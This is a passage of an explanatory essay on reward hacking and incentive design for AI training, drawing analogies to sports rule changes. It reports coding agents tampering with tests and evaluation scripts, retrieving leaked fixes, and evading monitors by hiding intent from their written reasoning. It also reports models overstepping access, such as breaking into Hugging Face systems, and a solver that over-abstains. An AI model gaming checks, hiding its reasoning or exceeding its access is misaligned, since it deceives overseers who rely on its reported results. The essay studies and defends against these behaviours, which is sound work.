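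The theorem is useful when the main reward is right but the system learns too slowly. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded its boat only for finishing and had used the targets as hints. If the potential had counted the targets already hit, the boat would have gained points for knocking one over and lost them when it reappeared, so hitting the same targets repeatedly in the lagoon would have earned no net reward. But someone would still have had to decide to reward finishing.

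Engineers often do without the guarantee even when they could have it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of RL in robotics have used simpler, direct bonuses that can change the best policy. People who know how a robot should move may find it hard to express their advice as one number per state. Engineers who use direct bonuses accept the risk of behavior like the bicycle's circling and correct the reward when they see it.

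### Searching for the right change

If a fix has to change the best policy, the designer needs a way to find one that changes it in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues treat this search as a mathematical problem. The designer has a set of possible changes $\Delta$ to the environment $e$, limited by cost or by what is permissible. A change produces a new environment $e'$. The agent has preferences and abilities $\theta$, and a decision function $f(\theta,e')$ gives the choices that are best for it there. The designer has a goal function $G$, which scores the agent's choice $x$ and can also count the cost of the change. In the simplest case the designer knows $\theta$ and solves

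$$\max_{\Delta}\ \min_{x \in f(\theta,e')} G(x,\Delta)$$

The minimum covers cases where two choices are equally good for the agent. The designer then assumes that the agent will take the one that is worse for the designer. A finishing bonus would therefore not count as a fix if it only made racing earn as much reward as circling.

Usually the designer doesn't know exactly what the agent wants. Zhang and colleagues handle this with repeated trials. The designer picks a guess about $\theta$ that fits everything observed so far, finds a change that would produce the desired behaviour if the guess were right, makes the change and watches. If the agent does something else, that guess is ruled out and the designer picks another. When the list of possible guesses $I$ is finite, the procedure comes within $\kappa$ of the best achievable value after at most

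$$\left\lceil \log_2 \left\lceil \frac{G_u - G_l}{\kappa} \right\rceil \right\rceil + |I|$$

rounds, where $G_u$ and $G_l$ are the highest and lowest possible values. With values from 0 to 100, a tolerance of 5 and 20 candidate guesses, that is 5 plus 20, or 25 rounds.

This is close to what a league does when it watches a season and then adjusts a rule, except that the designer is guaranteed to finish. The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the designer can see what the agent does, and Zhang and colleagues say they mostly set aside the hidden actions that concern economists who study contracts. The second is that the designer knows how the agent turns its preferences into decisions, which is hard to know in RL. OpenAI knew exactly what reward its boat received and still did not foresee that it would circle in the lagoon.

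They also consider an agent that looks ahead and acts to influence the next change. If it is patient enough, such an agent still ends up doing what the designer wants in one special case, where the designer cares only about getting one particular decision and the agent prefers any change to its current environment. An agent that is doing well by exploiting a loophole would not meet the second condition.

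Later researchers have relaxed some of these demands. *Learning to Design Games* lets the environment learn too, adjusting a maze in response to an agent's performance, so nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour by analysis. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* notes that there are usually too many possible changes to search in full. The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by making the unwanted behaviour harmless. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, a machine dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, and changing the room prevents the damage without altering the machine's policy.

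### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

When designers can't remove a loophole, they can penalize its use instead. In his classic 1968 account of how penalties work, the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this account to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They say a model has an incentive for a behaviour when training makes that behaviour more likely, so the model need not consciously weigh rewards.

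Their model has two AI systems. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send an answer for a full check. The solver receives $r_A$ if its answer passes the check or nobody checks it, and a lower reward $r_M$ if a check finds misconduct. Misconduct also brings an extra gain $\Omega$, for example because earlier training favoured plausible wrong answers over admitting uncertainty. If $p_{\text{audit}}$ is the probability of a check, good behaviour pays better when

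$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega$$

Suppose the gain from misconduct is 0.5, an answer that passes earns 1, and one that is caught earns −1. Getting caught lowers the reward by 2, so the auditor must check more than 25 percent of answers to deter misconduct. If a caught answer earns −4 instead, getting caught lowers the reward by 5, and checking more than 10 percent is enough.

The inequality also fits the leagues' penalties. An umpire can see every late pitch, so a small penalty of one ball is enough to make pitchers hurry. Salary-cap fraud is much harder to detect, which may be why the Melbourne Storm's punishment was so severe.

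The argument so far assumes that every check is correct. Suppose the judge flags 80 percent of bad answers but also 20 percent of good ones. Misbehaving then adds only 60 percent as much to the expected penalty as before, and with the original penalty the auditor must send more than 42 percent of answers for checking. If the judge flags 60 percent of bad answers and 40 percent of good ones, even checking every answer is not enough, and the developer would need a harsher penalty or a better judge. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, and optimizers often learn to exploit the judge's errors.

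### Who keeps the auditor working?

Auditing costs something too, and in Agarwal and colleagues' model the auditor learns from its own rewards. It earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching misconduct, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. If the solver behaves well with probability $p_{\text{align}}$, auditing is worthwhile only when

$$p_{\text{align}} < \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

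With a reward of 1 for a catch, a penalty of 0.1 for each check and a penalty of 0.5 for a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.6. The auditor therefore does better by doing nothing once the solver behaves well more than 60 percent of the time.

If nobody audits, the solver misbehaves, which makes auditing worthwhile, but once auditing makes the solver behave, the auditor has no reason to continue. In this example, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour only when the solver behaves well 60 percent of the time and the auditor checks 25 percent of answers. Raising the penalty for a caught answer from −1 to −4 cuts the checks to 10 percent and leaves good behaviour at 60 percent, which game theorists call the paradox of penalties. In the model, the way to improve the solver's behaviour is to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 4 would lift good behaviour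 to about 87 percent.

People follow this logic only partly. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deterred offenders more than predicted. The balance point is also unstable for systems that learn gradually, which may circle it without ever settling. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should keep changing during training, so that the solver stays honest without constant audits.

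### The coding experiment

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on programming problems, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail or abstained. The benchmark's tests showed whether the program worked.

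They began by stating what they wanted, separately from what either model would earn:

| Outcome | Value to the designers |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Program cut off before its end | 0.0 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1.0 |

They also wrote eight sets of training rewards, a default and seven variants that, for instance, rewarded abstaining more or punished missed bugs more heavily. A controller chose one set at the start of each of 80 rounds. The solver trained for 75 steps under those rewards, and then the auditor did the same. The controller then measured the pair's value on problems held back from training and updated its estimate for that set, giving recent results more weight. It chose the next set by Thompson sampling, which meant drawing a random score around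 each set's estimate, with a wider spread for sets it had tried less, and picking the set with the highest score.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured what they call the solver's hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which it submitted a wrong program. On validation problems, the rate with adaptive rewards was 28.6 percent, 52 percent lower than the 59.8 percent achieved by the best of the other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, it was 56.75 percent, 32 percent lower than with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers.

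| Wrong programs | Validation problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 61.9% | 85.25% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 56.75% |
| Adaptive rewards, abstaining blocked | 58% | 85% |

When the researchers prevented the trained solver from abstaining (last row), it failed about as often as the original model. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the solver had become little better at programming and much better at recognizing when it would fail. When forced to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had chosen to skip, it got 99 percent wrong. Abstaining is useful, since a user can do more with "I don't know" than with a broken program. The tradeoff is that the solver also got fewer LiveCodeBench problems right overall than the one with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

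A cruder reward for abstaining backfired. In a separate run without an auditor, the solver earned 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong program. It learned to abstain on 97.5 percent of validation problems and on all 400 from LiveCodeBench. Its hallucination rate was close to zero, so it would have ranked as the best system in the study on that measure alone. To maximize its expected reward, it should have attempted any problem that it had more than a 10 percent chance of solving. It had probably settled on a safe policy that earned less reward than it could have.

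Keeping the default rewards throughout failed in the way the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor found fewer bugs to report, and by round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time. The default gave the solver a reward of 0.1 for a wrong program that nobody caught, the same as for abstaining, so once the auditor had nearly stopped reporting bugs, the solver risked almost no reward by guessing.

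The designers' own table of values can also favor submitting a wrong program over abstaining, although Agarwal and colleagues say they prefer abstaining. A wrong program that the auditor catches is worth 0.5, while abstaining is worth only 0.1. If the auditor catches a fraction $c$ of wrong programs, submitting one is worth $0.5c - (1-c)$ on average, which exceeds 0.1 when $c$ is above about 73 percent. A pair of models could therefore score well by having one write bad code for the other to catch. Valuing abstention less than a caught error may partly explain why the adaptive system scored lower on overall value than its rivals on LiveCodeBench, where it abstained much more often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the difficulty of the problems, and both explanations could be right.

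It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds, it used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, about as evenly as a controller choosing at random would have. Its final estimates for the sets all lay between 0.260 and 0.278. The main comparisons include fixed rewards but no random switching, so the benefit may have come from changing the rewards regularly, regardless of which set came next.

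How often the rewards changed also seems to have mattered. With roughly the same amount of training, 40 longer rounds worked better than 80, and 160 short ones worked worst. If the rewards change before the models have adapted to them, the controller learns little about whether they worked, just as a league would learn little from rules it rewrote every month.

These results come from one training run per method, on a small model, with tests that could settle who was right. The solver's fault was guessing when it should have abstained. The experiment gave it no way to tamper with the tests or find a leaked answer, so the results are better evidence that changing incentives can reduce guessing than that penalties can stop a system from exploiting loopholes.

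### Protecting a coding agent's environment

A coding agent, which can run commands and edit files as well as write a program, has many more ways to cheat. It might work on a copy of a software project and receive its reward when the project's tests pass. In reviewing earlier research, Agarwal and colleagues note that coding agents exploit or modify tests when doing so earns reward. A developer can close the most obvious routes by changing the environment:

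- Delete leaked answers. A project's version history may contain the very repair that the agent is supposed to write, so the developer removes the later versions before training starts.
- Isolate the tests. If the verifier runs its own copy, stored where the agent cannot write, editing the visible copy gains nothing.
- Restrict access. Without a network connection, the agent cannot download a published solution.
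- Audit the runs. A person or another model reads the record of what the agent did, and the developer withholds the reward if it cheated.

The first three work like the shot clock, in that they apply to every run and nobody has to judge whether the agent was playing fair. An audit is more like enforcing a salary cap, because its success depends on how much the auditor can see. Its advantage is that it can catch a trick the developer never thought to block.

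Agarwal and colleagues used several limits of this kind even in their simpler experiment. Each test had one second to run and 256 megabytes of memory, and programs could import only approved libraries. Such a list mainly reflects the loopholes that developers had thought of. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend keeping containment and permission limits alongside well-designed incentives. They did not measure how often the solver would have cheated without these limits, or whether the combination works better than either alone.

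To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers would need to train the same system with and without it, then count exploits using a method that training could not influence. The number of runs an auditor flags is a poor substitute because it can fall while cheating rises. Suppose a system cheats in 5 percent of runs and the auditor catches 80 percent of those, so it flags 4 percent of all runs. After more training, the system cheats in 10 percent of runs, but in subtler ways, and the auditor catches only 20 percent of those. It now flags 2 percent of all runs.

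Random checks can expose this. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but do not test, a procedure in which a more reliable judge reviews everything the auditor flags and a random sample of what it passes. If the judge reviews 5 percent of 1,000 unflagged runs and finds 3 cheats among those 50, the developer can estimate that about 60 of the 1,000 cheated. The sample also discourages the auditor from passing cheats, since it can lose reward for one that it let through. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that an organization can keep a monitor alert by occasionally planting violations for it to find. Planted cheats would also let a developer measure how many the auditor misses, but only for the kinds of cheating the developer can imagine. Detecting other kinds depends on the judge, and the estimate will not include any trick that fools it.

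## The case that fixes made by hand cannot keep up

Some people agree that developers should fix rewards and environments, but doubt that humans can do it quickly enough. A sports league has a few dozen clubs looking for loopholes, and it can close them in the off-season. When Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a family of language models, the system made about 25,000 attempts at tasks between updates. Nobody could read them all, and a trick that worked in a handful of attempts could spread before anyone noticed it.

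### Why patching may fall behind

The argument starts from how much a system can do. The CoastRunners boat could do little besides steer, but a coding agent can run commands, edit files and install software for hours. If it chooses among ten commands at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five commands and $10^{50}$ sequences of fifty. Nearly all of them are useless, but the developer has to close every loophole among them because the optimizer can exploit any one it finds.

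Stronger optimizers also find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Many patches make a loophole harder to reach, but exploiting it still earns a higher score than doing the task as intended. A system that searches widely enough will eventually get around such a patch, and the number of people who write patches grows much more slowly than the computing power used to search.

Automating the patches would help with both problems if the defender improved as fast as the attacker, but it would not supply missing information about what developers want. Developers cannot list in advance every objectionable way to complete a task, and they often discover an objection only when they see the behaviour. A model that judges attempts for them has the same difficulty, because it learns what they want from a limited number of human-labelled examples. The system in training, by contrast, learns from a score on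 every attempt it makes, whether or not the score is right.

One response is to treat the reward as uncertain. A developer could keep a range of possible rewards, weight each by how likely it is to be the right one, and train the system to do well on average across them. Shortcuts that look slightly better under one reward but disastrous under several others would score poorly. But someone must still decide which rewards are plausible and how likely each is, which requires much of the same missing information, and the calculations take a lot of computing power.

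This argument concerns the long run, and much present-day gaming is cruder. Any competent judge would have objected when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but no such judgement was included in the reward. Better engineering could close many such gaps before the deeper limits matter.

### Are the rules ever what people want?

*Confucianism in AI Alignment*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, imagines a company that chooses its managers by tests and exercises. Soon the candidates who game the tests get the jobs. The post contrasts two simplified answers from ancient Chinese thought. Confucians would ask the candidates to be virtuous, while Legalists would redesign the tests. The post sides with the Legalists, arguing that virtue would not be enough. Even if nobody tried to cheat, the company would promote some candidates who happened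 to have habits that the tests wrongly reward. AI training likewise keeps whatever scores well, with or without any intent to cheat.

A commenter on *Confucianism in AI Alignment* replied that this is like solving the problem of writing correct software by saying "make correct software". The commenter added that "the rules are never the real thing that is wanted", and that selection keeps widening the gap between the rules and what is wanted. The post's author strongly agreed, but answered partly that AI developers can choose a system's whole environment, copy the system at will and replay what it did, none of which a company can do with its managers. Even so, the author expected clever incentives to fail without a full theory of what people value. Another reader added that the worst behaviour may occur on examples that nobody checks, where a better scoring rule makes no difference.

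### When can an optimizer game a proxy reward?

The commenter's complaint has a mathematical counterpart. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward, the one used in training, could lower the true reward, which measures the intended goal. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

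$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition. For any such set, the proxy and the true reward are hackable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues are safe in this sense because they leave the whole ranking unchanged.

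An example with three policies shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a boat can finish a race fast, finish slowly or never finish, and the proxy rewards only a fast finish.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A: finishes fast | 10 | 10 |
| B: finishes slowly | 6 | 0 |
| C: never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A in 30% of runs, C in the rest | 3 | 3 |

When only A, B and C are available, the proxy is safe because it never reverses a preference, though it misses the difference between B and C. The mixed policy in the last row introduces a reversal. Switching to it from B raises the proxy value from 0 to 3 but lowers the true value from 6 to 3.

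The same thing happens with any proxy that ranks policies differently. The true reward gives B the same value as a mixture that plays A in 60 percent of runs, while the proxy gives it the same value as a mixture that never plays A. The two rewards therefore rank B and any mixture between those percentages in opposite orders. To prevent this, the percentages would have to match for every policy, which would make the proxy the true reward on a different scale. This argument works for policies that make one random choice at the start of a run. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for policies that choose again at every step.

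More encouragingly, they also proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is a safe proxy that is not constant and does not rank all the policies the same way the true reward does. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms that matter equally to its owner. It is safe to reward the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

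The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but not that training would find it or that the harm would be large. A drop in true reward from 6 to 5.99 counts as much as a drop from 6 to 0. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, though Skalse and colleagues note that a system learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They describe their definition as arguably too strict, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking by taking some care.

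The theorem rules out a guarantee for almost any simplified reward, but not good results. Basketball's rules were probably hackable in this sense before the shot clock and probably still are, but the clock removed one of the worst things a club could do to a game.

### A rule-maker that improves with the optimizer

Proponents of this view argue that if the optimizer keeps improving, the checks on it must improve too. One speculative design for this resembles a court system, with appeals, confessions, a record of past cases and judges of increasing rank.

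The case begins with tasks that cannot be done honestly. If a developer forgets to include a file that the task requires, cheating is the only way to earn the reward, and training will reinforce any cheating that works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes programming tasks whose instructions depended on private Slack discussions, and tests that accepted an answer only if it reproduced a typo. Tasks that the team's model never solved were much more likely to have such defects. The team used a second model to filter out defective tasks before training.

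The court-like design would let the agent appeal instead. The agent could stop work and claim that the task was impossible or the verifier broken. It would have to attach easily checked evidence, such as a listing that shows a file is missing, or ask a precise question about an ambiguous instruction. A judge that uses little compute would decide clear cases and pass the rest to judges that use more, with a human as the last judge. If the appeal succeeded, the attempt would not count. Otherwise the agent would keep its original reward.

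To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent must also state the probability $q$ that its appeal will succeed. The Brier rule then charges it $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the real chance of success is $p$, the average charge is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears only when $q$ equals $p$, so the agent does best by giving its honest estimate. If an appeal has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, an agent that says 70 percent receives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 if the agent hedges at 50 percent and to 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

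The rule leaves two gaps. An agent that never appeals avoids any penalty, so the design would sometimes force it to consider an appeal at a random moment and penalize it if it then gave a high probability to a complaint it had not raised. Developers would also plant tasks they know are broken, although an agent might learn to recognize them. An agent can also avoid a penalty by filing a nonsensical appeal and giving it a 0 percent chance. A fixed penalty for each failed appeal would discourage this without affecting the agent's honesty about the odds, because the penalty would not depend on $q$. But it would also deter some borderline appeals that deserved a hearing.

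The verifier has an advantage over the agent because it can write new tests aimed at the agent's weaknesses and keeps an archive of every exploit that anyone has caught. The agent cannot see that archive during an attempt, and carries over only what earlier training has left in its policy. Exploits that once worked should therefore stop working. A verifier rewarded for finding faults could reject good work over trivial ambiguities, which is one reason to let the agent appeal.

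After each attempt, the agent also makes a confession, an idea OpenAI had already explored. The agent reports any cheating in enough detail for someone to check, for example by naming the line of a test file it changed. It then states how likely a judge is to confirm the report and how likely the verifier is to have spotted the same cheating. A confession of cheating that the agent expects the verifier to have missed is especially valuable, because it points to a weakness nobody else has found. Developers must keep the reward for confessing separate from training on the task, or the agent may learn to cheat so that it has something to confess.

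The verifier and the agent write their reports independently, and a higher judge compares them:

| Verifier's report | Agent's report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | No cheating | The reward stands, and the judge audits a random few |
| Cheating | No cheating | If the judge confirms it, the agent loses reward for concealment |
| No cheating | Cheating | If the judge confirms it, the verifier loses reward and the trick enters the archive |
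| Cheating | The same cheating | The judge confirms it, and both gain for accuracy while the attempt earns a penalty |

Audits in the first row are meant to catch an agent that has fooled the verifier and not confessed. Even rare audits can catch an agent that cheats repeatedly. If the judge audits a random 2 percent of these attempts and always recognizes the trick, an agent that uses it 100 times has about a 13 percent chance of never being caught.

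### How the Qwen Team monitored its coding agents

Nobody seems to have built all of this, but *The Verification Horizon* reports a training run with a smaller system of the same kind. The agents repaired bugs in public software projects. Each task came from a change the project's developers had made, and the agent earned its reward when its repair passed the tests that came with that change.

The Qwen Team distinguishes two sources of contamination. One is leakage from the environment, such as test scripts the agent can edit. The other is the agent's own search for a shortcut, such as looking up the original repair online. The team had already cleaned the project histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed its agent's behavior during training, when 59.99 percent of all attempts passed the tests.

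| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Leakage from the environment* | | |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the repair to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| *Shortcuts the agent sought out* | | |
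| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Attempts that exploited the environment passed less often than average, which suggests that the earlier repairs had removed much of the benefit. Retrieving a ready-made solution still helped. These are correlations, and agents may tamper mainly when a task is hard, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts whatever the repairs had achieved. But if the figures are roughly right, the hand-made fixes worked on the leaks that people had foreseen, and the agent's remaining advantage came from information it retrieved.

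The team therefore added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt, including its commands, network use and file edits. The monitor checked the record against a list of suspicious patterns, which gave the evidence to look for, the leak it suggested and the response for each pattern. A match reduced the reward. At regular intervals, a reviewing model examined a sample of recent attempts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor. When the reviewer saw a new trick recurring, it went on the list for the next round of training.

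The results below cover three collections of real software bugs. A solution that passed the tests counted as hacked if it set off the monitor and clean if it did not.

| | Hacked, no monitoring | Hacked, with monitoring | Clean, no monitoring | Clean, with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% |
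| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% |
| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

With hacked and clean solutions counted together, the unmonitored agent passed the tests 68.8 percent of the time on average, and the monitored one 61.1 percent. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored agent, which cheated in two in five of its successes. The Qwen Team also reports that the unmonitored agent's clean solutions fell sharply late in training, when its pass rate could still look good.

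The monitor used in training was also used to count cheating, so the fall to 0.56 percent may partly reflect better hiding. Hiding is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the gain in clean solutions would disappear only if the monitor had missed cheating in about a third of the monitored agent's apparently clean solutions, even if it missed none in the unmonitored agent's. Some of the improvement could also come from the monitor having wrongly flagged unmonitored attempts that looked up a page but would have succeeded anyway.

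The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a system improves, and that verifiers must keep evolving with it. Its experiment is good evidence for monitoring, but it compares an evolving monitor only with no monitor. A third agent, trained with just the original list of patterns, would have shown how much the updates mattered.

The team found a similar pattern in web design, where passing tests is little evidence that a page looks right. When a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, the system being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the working page was less exposed to padding and gave better results without the growth in length.

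### Looking for loopholes before training starts

A developer can also use an optimizer to find the loopholes first. Xiaomi's team did this after early versions of its model learned to find published repairs instead of writing their own. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, but it installed a newer release and read the answer in its source code.

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team first removed leaked solutions from its environments and restricted network access. It then had a "hack agent" try to break the environments, starting with known exploits and searching for others. The agent found many that the team had never seen in training and had not blocked. The team fixed those, ran the agent again, and found more. It repeated this until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

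Xiaomi's team kept auditing attempts during training, because a system that improves may find exploits the hack agent missed. A grading model also compared attempts at the same task and cancelled the reward for confirmed cheating. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. But each update used about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been almost 500 confirmed hacks per update, plus any the graders missed.

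Rule-makers in games can use the same method. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested new rules for chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, without human examples. The researchers trained it from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling, and examined the strategies that emerged. They could then compare how often each version ended in a draw and how much each piece was worth. Some versions produced fewer draws than ordinary chess.

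Baseball's minor-league trials needed real players and whole seasons to answer such questions. AlphaZero needs neither, and it can also get close to the best strategy under new rules, which human players may take years to find. But it needs a complete simulation of the game, which is easy to build for chess and very hard for a sport in which people get tired, argue and lose their nerve. Someone must also decide whether the resulting games are good.

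A very simple search can find some loopholes. The Caribbean Cup organizers could have used a program to check, for every plausible score in the last group match, whether either team would be better off conceding a goal. It would have found the situation at 2–1 that led Barbados to score in its own net.

### What would the verifier learn from?

The proposal for an evolving verifier borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The developer knows which images are real, so they can always check the second model's answers. A developer training a verifier for coding agents usually has no comparable set of attempts reliably labeled as honest or dishonest. The verifier and the agent could therefore both get better at a contest that no longer reflects what the developer wants.

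In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of drift on a task whose true score they could calculate. A language model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features that mattered. Only 124,416 different requests were possible, so a program could work out exactly which features settled each decision. The researchers trained the model against several flawed verifiers while tracking its true score with the exact one.

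One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. By the end, its score from the flawed verifier was 0.940, which would have looked like a success without an exact verifier to show that its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

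Other flaws were harmless. Using a language model to judge the answers did no damage, because it still ranked them in much the right order. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict what kind of trouble a verifier would cause, partly from how often it preferred the worse of two sample explanations. The verifier that encouraged padding preferred the worse one 20.8 percent of the time, and it caused harm in all ten repeat runs, though the amount varied. So a verifier can be imperfect and still safe to train on. A developer can test for some dangerous flaws in advance, but the test requires examples with known true scores.

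Leagues get such information from spectators, who stop buying tickets when a sport becomes dull, and AI developers can get it from users. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply from the engineers as approval, disapproval or neither. After the opening requests, 20 percent of replies were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive, because satisfied people tended to move on to the next job. Training on these labels produced a score of 28.1 percent on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Users can tell the developer a lot about whether the work was useful, but they are less likely to notice that the agent copied it.

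### Shared blind spots

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail on different occasions. Suppose the verifier misses 10 percent of cheating and the agent fails to confess 20 percent. If the failures are independent, only 2 percent escapes both checks. If the agent stays silent whenever the verifier would miss the cheating, 10 percent escapes and the confessions add nothing. The agent has a reason to learn that pattern, and the forecasts the design requires of what the verifier will detect could help it do so.

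In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that systems and their evaluators often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Their clearest example is an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model could learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and keep cheating. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which regularly retraining the reward model reduced the problem, but only when the researchers updated it in particular ways.

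A verifier that shares a system's weaknesses can still be useful. In one experiment, the Qwen Team used the same model to write and grade whole software projects. Training on the projects it graded highly gave a final score of 23.52, compared with 21.61 for a random selection of the same size. This was a modest gain, in a test environment without network access, where the agents could not raise their scores by downloading solutions. To make verifiers' errors more independent, developers can use verifiers with different training histories and choose among them at random.

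### Who checks the last judge?

Each new judge in the court-like design needs someone to check it, as the Qwen Team found when it built an agent to evaluate complete software projects. The agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it, which hid the faults it was supposed to find, and sometimes made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but the share fell to 59.6 percent when the team added still more rules.

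The design gives higher judges more time and computing power, and lets them replay an attempt from any point and read all the earlier reports. This works when checking a claim is easier than making it, as with a claim that a file is missing. *The Verification Horizon* argues that the reverse is becoming true of complex programs, which a capable agent can write more easily than anyone can verify. The higher judges would then be weakest on the elaborate work where cheating is hardest to see.

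A human final reviewer has very little time for each case. In Xiaomi's run, checking one attempt in a thousand would have meant reading about 25 records between updates, each roughly as long as a novel. People could read only a small sample or rely on a model's summary, which is itself a judgement they would need to check.

Defenders of the design accept that a strong enough optimizer could get past every layer. They aim only to make cheating harder than doing the task properly. That is plausible for a small bug that the agent knows how to fix. It is much less plausible for a task beyond the agent's abilities. An honest attempt would then earn no reward, and an appeal would fail because the task itself is possible.

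## The case for changing the players

If a system cannot do its task honestly, it gains from any loophole its developer has missed. Some people therefore want to train systems not to use loopholes, even ones they would gain from. Sport, most famously cricket, takes a similar approach through norms of fair play, which discourage some legal ways of winning.

### The spirit of cricket

In a 2023 match between England and Australia, the England batter Jonny Bairstow stepped forward after a delivery, wrongly thinking that play had stopped. The Australian wicketkeeper, Alex Carey, threw the ball at the stumps, the wooden posts behind the batter, and got him out. Australia won later that day. Everyone agreed that Bairstow was out under the laws. Australia's captain, Pat Cummins, thought Carey had also acted within the "spirit of cricket", but England's captain, Ben Stokes, disagreed.

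That quarrel prompted A.H.'s post on cricket and Goodhart's law. A.H. argues that a tactic such as feigning injury helps a football team only if its opponents don't use it. Once every team does, nobody has an advantage and the game is worse to watch. Cricket avoids some of this, in A.H.'s view, because nobody has fully defined the spirit of the game. If someone did, players would look for the most effective tactic the definition allowed. As it is, they sometimes give up an advantage the laws allow. In 2011 India's captain, MS Dhoni, withdrew an appeal against England's Ian Bell, who was out after some confusion, and let him go on batting.

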